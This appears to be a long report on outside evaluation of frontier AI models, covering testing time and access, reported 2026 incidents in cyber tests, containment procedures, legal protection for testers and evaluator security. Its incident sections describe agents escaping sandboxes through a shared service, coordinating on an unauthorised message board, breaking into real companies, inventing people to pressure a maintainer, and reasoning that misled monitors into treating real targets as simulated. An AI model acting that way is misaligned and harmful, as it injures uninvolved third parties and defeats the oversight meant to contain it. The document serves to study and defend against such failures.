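SecureBio had three weeks, or about 16 working days, which is less than the 20 in AL1. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests to find obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

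When a task runs for days, a short testing window leaves little time to correct mistakes. If a model works on a task for three days and the evaluator then discovers that a tool was set up wrongly, the evaluator has to fix the tool and start again. One week allows two rounds at most, with almost no time left to read the records, while four weeks would allow up to nine. Running many copies at once provides more attempts, if the developer allows enough computation, but an error in the set-up then spoils all of them.

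More staff can shorten reading and preparation but cannot make the model finish its tasks sooner. An evaluator should therefore base the length of the testing window on the longest task, allowing time to repeat it in full at least once. The developer also needs to keep the same model snapshot available throughout, and preferably after release, so that someone else can rerun the test.

### Testing an earlier snapshot

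A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model before release. Testers can limit this problem by doing the slow work on an earlier, similar snapshot and repeating a smaller set of tests on the final one.

METR did something close to this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After evaluating GPT-5, it had concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It therefore mainly had to establish that the newer model was only a small improvement. It found no important change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. It also measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the existing trend.

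This saves time, but the evaluator often has to take the developer's word for what has changed. The approach is also unsuitable if the new model is much more capable than the old one, or has tools or training that the old one lacked.

When the released model differs from the tested one, the result still applies only to the tested snapshot. How much it says about the release depends on what the evaluator found:

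- If it found a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that the released model has it too, unless a new test shows otherwise.
- If it found nothing, more training or better tools may since have produced the ability. The evaluator should repeat its most informative tasks on the final version, and do a fuller test if the scores have risen by more than chance would explain.
- If it tested safeguards, it should repeat the test after any change to them. A developer can change a classifier in a day without touching the model's weights.

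If there is no time to repeat any tests, the report should name the snapshot that was tested and list any later changes to the model. The developer should not present the result as a test of the released model.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outsiders unusually broad access in a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. The process had three steps:

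1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. After METR's private reports, each company approved what METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise the rest.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

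METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to stop. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing a model alone, because the conclusion also depends on how a company monitors its agents.

The pilot doesn't fit one access level. METR's summary lists black-box access with the chain of thought, which belongs in AL1, and does not mention fine-tuning or activations. But METR learned more about internal use and monitoring than even AL3 calls for. An evaluator should therefore report separately the model access, information and time it had, because a single level would hide such differences.

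The companies could also leave silently at any point before approving the release of any private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out. A company with damaging evidence would have had the most reason to leave. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is unsuitable for ranking them.

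METR designed the pilot to assess whole companies periodically, whether or not they are about to release a model. Its later study of Anthropic shows why this is useful, since an evaluation tied to a public launch would have missed three unreleased models that the study covered. Those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the study drew on internal data and employee interviews from mid-August to late October.

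### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, or carry knowledge from one company to another. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

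Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators work through an interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can set accounts to expire automatically, log what each person opens, and have evaluators read the most sensitive documents on site. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that hide a model's contents even from its testers, could eventually allow deeper access, but they are still inefficient for very large computations.

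These measures address much of the objection to AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider clearly feasible for developers. OpenAI had provided fine-tuning and log-probabilities by 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers several versions of their classifiers. But these examples come from separate arrangements, so they show that each kind of access is possible, but not that anyone has offered all of AL2 at once.

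The access levels also rank access by how much of the model an evaluator can see, which is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do. A stolen key to a helpful-only version, which belongs in AL1, could help an attacker directly, while stolen log-probabilities would mainly help a competitor. Developers should therefore protect a helpful-only version at least as carefully as the deeper access in AL2.

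Outside evaluations also take up staff time at the developer, where employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work. METR thanked employees at all four companies for their substantial effort on its pilot, which had no established template. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce this work. A developer with little staff time should decide what to provide first, since extra documents are of little use to an evaluator that has no time to read them.

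The remaining objection is that four weeks is a long delay when a competitor is about to release its own model. Deeper access can only partly make up for having less time. Log-probabilities can reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs, but most kinds of deeper access take longer to use. Starting with an earlier snapshot avoids more of the delay. If a company's employees have already been using a model for weeks, an outside evaluator could have been testing it then too.

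## Keeping the model under test from harming others

Evaluators with deep access often test models whose safeguards are off, so a test can cause the harm that testers want to prevent. In 2026, models under test broke into companies unconnected to the tests and tried to deceive people who did not know a test was taking place.

### Why cyber tests are especially risky

In a cyber evaluation, testers switch off the model's safeguards, tell it to attack a target, give it the tools, and may leave it working for more than a day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will therefore probably happen eventually.

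Impossible tasks add to the risk, because an agent that cannot solve a task as intended may look for another way, which may lead it out of the test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its report on the break-in, OpenAI says that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board to help each other, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

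### The incidents of 2026

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI's own staff ran this test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could get software through a shared internal service, and they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, using login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, to look for material that would help them solve their tasks. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that another organisation ran on a cloud platform.

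Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were misusing the shared service, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

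The security company Irregular built the tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew about the connection.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
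- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic discovered these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, since the first search missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across that one in August while collecting records for METR,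 then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, but it later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it. Testers therefore cannot count on a model to stop when it reaches a real system.

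Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google attacked real companies. In both companies' tests, a configuration error had given the model internet access. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company and changed its internal systems, according to an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

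Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain. That explains the attack by Opus 4.7, but Anthropic says each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* adds that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been. OpenAI had also reported an incident in Irregular's tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

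The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models in its test internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

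AISI had not told the agents to stay off the live internet, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Later that day, AISI disabled all access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

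Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates aren't directly comparable, partly because later agents at AISI reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. But they show that a low rate in one set-up is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester or developer found out | When those affected heard from them | When they told the public |
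|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it could reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Date not published | After August |
| Meta | Date not published | Late July | Date not published | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September, after a press report |
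| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, by 4 August | 4 August |

### A procedure for containing the test

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and OpenAI has published a plan for its own tests. Most of the following procedure comes from these two sources.

1. **Write down the scope.** The tester lists the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network the model may use, and includes them in every prompt. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false. Instructions do help. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often with the instructions and tools of its coding product as with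 the brief instructions it uses in research. The tester should also confirm that the task has a permitted solution and that no fictional name belongs to a real organisation. People register new domains all the time, so Irregular recommends repeating the check on names before each run.

2. **Isolate the test from the internet by default.** Under Anthropic's practices, the sandbox can connect only to the model, and the access keys stay outside it. OpenAI's experience shows that this must include any shared service that the sandbox can reach. The company now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of computers it runs on. If an agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, the other layer should still contain it.

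3. **Check the isolation before the test.** The tester first tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, which would have exposed the open connection at Irregular. To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic recommends having the model examine the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should watch closely, and the trial should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A short trial isn't enough, since it would probably miss an escape route that a model finds only once in thousands of runs.

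4. **Monitor the test live.** An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, blocks anything out of scope, ends the run and alerts a person. It has to know the scope because attacks are a normal part of a cyber test, and a monitor that reports every attack will be useless. It also should not trust the model's own explanation. When Anthropic tried some newer monitors on the records of its incidents, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning persuaded them that the targets were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents, so new kinds of attack will be a harder test.

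5. **Give someone the authority to stop.** Under OpenAI's new rules, the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, when the on-call staff saw no need to stop, such a rule would have required them to prove that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds. Restarting a test needs a named person's approval too, and that person should know how the agents got out and whether anyone has fixed every route they used.

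6. **Notify those affected.** The tester should warn an organisation on the day it finds credible evidence of a break-in, even if it doesn't yet know everything that happened. Until then, the victim may not know that it has to change its passwords or remove malicious code. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. Anthropic's practices for outside testers do not mention notification, and OpenAI's plan says only that someone should have the authority to coordinate it "where appropriate". Testers should therefore agree on a deadline and a contact person beforehand, and keep the logs that a victim will need for its own investigation.

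7. **Publish an account.** It should say who ran the test, which safeguard failed, what harm followed and when the victims heard about it, without identifying them against their wishes or explaining how to repeat the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the day after connecting its agents to Hugging Face and added dated updates as it learned more. Early accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic's was, so someone independent should review them. The reviewer also needs a wide enough scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), which left out the warnings in May and June.

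AISI's case shows why the order matters. AISI stopped its test within an hour of the alert, but some of the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Live monitoring might have caught that activity sooner, and isolation would have kept the agents away from the public.

A developer should also describe its test safeguards when it publishes the results, so that readers can tell whether a high score came from a contained test.

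### Who is responsible when a contractor runs the test

After the incidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic and Meta described their own responsibility differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Record reported that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

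Anthropic's position is the better starting point. The developer decides whether to supply a powerful model without its usual safeguards, and it can refuse until it sees evidence that the test is secure. It also knows the most about what the model can do. A victim has no relationship with either company and shouldn't have to find out which one left a connection open before getting help.

The contractor is still responsible for what it controls. It builds the environment, chooses the names and can see the network traffic. A contractor's error can also affect many developers, as Irregular's did. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google's incident happened in May. A contractor that reviewed its logs after each test could have warned Google much earlier, and perhaps prevented some of the later incidents.

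Developers may also contribute to a contractor's mistakes by asking for results too quickly. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more. That leaves little time to run a long escape trial or read the logs carefully, and a developer that sets such a deadline shares responsibility for what the contractor has to skip.

A contract could divide the work like this:

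| Task | Developer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Approves the set-up in writing | Writes the tasks and checks the names |
| Isolation | Sees proof that it works before supplying the model | Builds it and tests it before every run |
| Monitoring | Shares what it knows about the model's risky behaviour and receives serious alerts | Watches every run |
| Stopping | Can cut off access to the model | Can end any run |
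| Notification | Makes sure that every victim hears in time | Tells the developer and the victims at once, and warns other customers that used the same environment |

These checks need not threaten the evaluator's independence, because the developer can inspect the network settings and receive alerts without seeing the tasks, solutions or scoring. If the two disagree about whether a run is safe, either should be able to stop it. If the developer stops it, the evaluator should be free to report that.

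AISI's responsibility is clearer than Irregular's, because AISI chose to allow internet access. The developers had agreed to let AISI test without their classifiers, but they did not run the test. A government tester should meet the same containment standard as a company, and ideally have an outside body check that it does. AISI plans to have METR review its incident.

### What isolation costs

Real attackers use the internet to look up flaws, download tools and study their targets. Irregular argues that some tests therefore need controlled internet access to be realistic. Without it, a model might fail a test that it would have passed with a search engine, and the developer could release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But Irregular doesn't say how much lower models score without internet access, so it is hard to judge how serious this problem is.

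Internet access can also make a result less accurate. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit a flaw themselves, but the models went online to look for the answers. A model that finds an answer this way gets a high score without having the ability the test measures. For many tests, isolating the model therefore both protects the public and makes the result more reliable.

Testers can often copy what the model needs into the sandbox in advance, such as software packages and public documents. They should avoid fetching material on demand through a shared service, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one. If a task needs the live internet, AISI now plans to allow only narrowly controlled access and to require a reason each time. Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect when the model leaves its declared scope and stop the run.

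A realistic test mainly benefits the developer and its future users, but much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part. The tester should therefore run the test in isolation first and add internet access only if the further results could change a decision about the model. If the model already crosses the danger threshold in isolation, a more realistic test may add little.

### Laboratory studies with people

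An uplift trial in a laboratory carries different risks. Participants, often with little experience, handle biological materials and may follow advice from a model with reduced safeguards. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found that such advice can be wrong.

The organisers should first replace the dangerous organism with a harmless one that requires similar skills. They should also check that the tasks together do not amount to training in making a weapon. A biosafety committee then reviews the organisms, equipment, waste disposal and level of containment. Even with a harmless organism, participants can injure themselves with chemicals, heat or sharp instruments, so a trained supervisor should be present throughout, with the authority to stop any procedure regardless of the model's advice.

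An ethics committee, called an institutional review board at US universities, separately reviews how the study treats its participants. Before agreeing to take part, participants need to know that the model may give them bad advice, and they must be free to leave without penalty. If the model has no safeguards, the organisers should also restrict what participants can ask, record the model's answers and close participants' accounts when the study ends. If a participant obtains dangerous information anyway, the supervisor should know whom to tell and how to keep it from spreading.

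## Protecting evaluators and the confidential material they hold

Evaluators ask models for weapons instructions, try to break the models' safeguards, and hold confidential information that competitors and criminals want. Some of this work can break a developer's rules or the law, even when the evaluator means well. Evaluators therefore need protection from lawsuits and retaliation, and developers must have good reasons to trust them with confidential information.

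### How the law can reach a good-faith tester

**Terms of service.** Commercial AI services generally forbid users to get around safeguards or seek help with weapons, and a tester may have to do both. Breaking these terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, but the developer can close the tester's account or sue. An evaluator with a contract has permission for the tests it covers, while a university researcher with an ordinary account does not.

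The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. This makes it harder to treat a forbidden prompt as hacking, but a tester who reaches another customer's data is still at risk. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover someone testing a model's knowledge of pathogens rather than looking for a security flaw.

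A developer also cannot authorise an attack on anyone else. When models under test broke into real companies in 2026, the developers' permission to run the tests did not amount to consent from those companies.

**Export controls.** Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. An evaluator with international staff may therefore need a licence before some of its staff can work on a restricted model. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable made this a practical concern in 2026. METR (2026) puts models under government access restrictions in the same sensitive category as models without safeguards.

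**Classified weapons information.** The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. A model could therefore produce restricted information during a test, and a tester who passed it on could break the law. This is a strong reason to leave detailed nuclear tests to government testers. Biology has no equivalent rule, because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

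### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers voluntarily protect good-faith research. The legal half of the safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. The technical half protects researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue would not restore a suspended account. Midjourney, for example, had suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

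A developer often cannot tell from a prompt whether a researcher or a criminal wrote it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting trusted organisations, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Criminals could still pose as researchers, but the promise to protect researchers covers only people who follow the reporting rules, and vetting would exclude many impostors.

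The proposal mainly helps people who test released products without a contract. It doesn't give them access to an unreleased model or one without safeguards, and a developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties.

Developers have adopted the proposal only in part. In their disclosure policies, OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but this does not clearly protect someone who studies a model's dangerous answers. OpenAI has also invited vetted researchers to attack its biology safeguards for a reward, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so they could not freely publish what they found.

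Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop in October 2024 that AI testers lack the settled rules security testers have about whom to tell about a flaw and when, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised the workshop. If a flaw affects a model that many companies build into their products, it isn't clear whether the tester should warn only the developer or those companies too.

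RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, ran a taskforce on access for outside evaluators. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), recommends that contracts include safe-harbour provisions. That suggests such provisions were not yet standard in May 2026.

### Retaliation and silence

A developer can punish an evaluator without suing it, by not inviting it back. An evaluator can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the developer to give notice and written reasons if it ends access early, and that preserves the evaluator's right to publish what it has already found.

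Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say between reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a listener could infer by elimination what it does have access to. These rules are sensible, but they limit what some of the people who know most about unreleased models can say about them in public.

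Developers' employees face similar limits. In May 2024, OpenAI removed clauses from its standard exit papers that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). This helped people who had left but did little for current employees, who can lose their jobs.

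### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated and suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face records. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI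 fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

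All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.
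- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

The three believe the stated reasons were pretexts. They had warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems' reasoning harder to monitor.

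Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal and that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company, whether the policies were clear, and whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and Mowshowitz, though critical of the company, acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have legal reasons not to. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because both sides may be unable to show what they contained.

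On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

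The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, and Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to do so. That is one side's report, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees cannot avoid a mistake that the company hasn't described.

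In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The rules should name the approved channels, the information employees may share and the person who can authorise them to share more. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research says which employees may speak freely, but leaves out most of the staff. A developer could instead let any employee answer an evaluator's questions through a channel that keeps a record. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should hold the record and open it only in a dispute, because the developer could otherwise use it to identify employees who had criticised the company.

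### The strain on testers

Red teamers may spend whole days imagining attacks and reading a model's responses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) argues that this work can harm their mental health in a particular way, because they have to play the attacker and draw out the harmful material themselves. It looks for protections in other professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. For example, an actor may have a routine for leaving a role behind after a performance, and therapists discuss difficult cases with a supervisor.

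This argument relies on comparison rather than a trial of what works for red teamers, but the protections it supports cost little and are unlikely to do harm. Employers can warn testers about the material beforehand, limit the hours they spend on it, rotate them between topics, and let them refuse a topic without penalty. Testers should also have access to counselling and time to talk with colleagues after a session. Contractors need the same protections as employees.

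Secrecy makes support harder to get, because a tester may be unable to tell friends or an ordinary therapist what happened at work. The employer should arrange a counsellor who is authorised to hear confidential details and who has a security clearance if the work is classified.

### Evaluators as targets

METR holds secrets from several competing developers, so a thief who broke into its systems might get material from all of them. It sorts company data into four categories:

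| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released |
| Generic model access | Keys to public models, and unpublished results about them |
| Sensitive model access | Keys to unreleased models or models without safeguards, and their outputs |
| Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training methods, release dates and internal incidents |

At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation has its own private copy of the code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. The easy mistakes it lists include naming a project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen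 and betting on prediction markets with inside knowledge of the topic.

This separation limits how much one careless or dishonest employee can reveal. It also leaves fewer colleagues who can check a surprising result, so an evaluator should include at least one reviewer in the group with access.

METR published its policy in February 2026. In March, an attacker got around it through a researcher who had no sensitive access. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, in an app written largely by AI. The app had a login page, but a flaw silently disabled it. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key to public models, and got the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

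METR missed the theft at first because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computation and produce many strange errors. The free credits also had no spending limit. METR has since added alerts for unusual use, tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside devices, and begun reviewing the security of apps that researchers make public.

In May, attackers who were probably after money or access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point,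 but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft. METR now keeps its public applications on separate infrastructure and has hired a security lead.

The separation worked in March because the researcher had no sensitive keys to lose, but it failed in May because someone had put sensitive data on a less protected system. Evaluators should regularly search such systems for material that doesn't belong there. The May incident also shows the value of a safe harbour, since METR learned of the flaw from an outsider willing to report it.

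### What the RUSI taskforce recommends

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, in a project supported by Google. They describe how giving evaluators access could lead to stolen models, leaked training methods, altered safeguards and other harm, and they rate the danger for each type of access.

Letting testers change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because a malicious tester could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Letting them send prompts is among the least risky forms of access, although someone could still use the answers to train a copy of the model. Stolen credentials and accounts that stay open too long increase the danger at every level of access. These risk ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

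The ratings, like the AL1 to AL3 levels, don't distinguish prompting an ordinary model from prompting one without safeguards. METR's categories handle this better, because they classify a key to a model without safeguards as sensitive.

The taskforce makes three main recommendations:

- **Use common terms for access.** The report suggests the AL1 to AL3 levels as a starting point, and wants developers and evaluators to match the level to the purpose of the test.
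- **Agree on shared security practices.** Evaluators should request only the access they need, and accounts should expire automatically. Both sides should agree on how to report leaks and dangerous discoveries, and developers should check an evaluator's security before granting access.
- **Learn from incidents.** Developers and evaluators should share information about security failures and use it to revise the risk ratings.

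The report makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, such as multifactor login and automatic expiry, and divides most other duties between developers and evaluators. But both of METR's incidents happened on systems that no developer controlled. Evaluators need the same technical controls on their own systems, and small evaluators may need funding for them.

The report recommends that developers review evaluators' query patterns and that both sides review session logs. This could expose a thief copying the model, but it could also compromise the test by showing the developer the secret questions. The developer could instead monitor only the number and timing of queries, while the evaluator keeps their content private and shows it to an independent investigator if something looks wrong.

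RUSI's summary of the report's key recommendations begins with a warning not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer can easily cite security as a general reason to refuse access, and an outsider will struggle to disprove it. The taskforce's ratings make a refusal like this easier to challenge, because the evaluator can ask which risk the developer is worried about and which control would reduce it. If the worry is stolen credentials, for example, the evaluator could work on the developer's own hardware. If no control is good enough, the developer should offer narrower access instead of none.

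## Measuring how large an evaluation effort was

A developer can truthfully write that testers found no dangerous ability in a model whether they tried ten times or ten thousand times. To judge how reassuring that is, readers need to know the evaluation effort, meaning the people, time, attempts, computation and access that went into the test. Although these are easy to count, readers can easily misinterpret them, because a large effort can still have little chance of finding anything.

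### What to count

| Quantity | What a reader learns from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and their expertise | How many people tried, and in which fields | How long each person worked, and on what |
| Person-hours | How much human work went in | How many different ideas the testers tried |
| Distinct tasks | How much ground the test covered | Whether the tasks were hard enough for this model |
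| Attempts per task | Whether a failure could have been bad luck | Whether anyone changed the approach between attempts |
| Tokens or money per attempt | How long the model could work before it had to stop | Whether it would have succeeded with more |
| Elicitation work | Whether testers improved the prompts and tools or trained the model further | How close they came to its full ability |
| Days of access | The longest project the testers could have finished | Days lost to set-up, refusals and broken tools |

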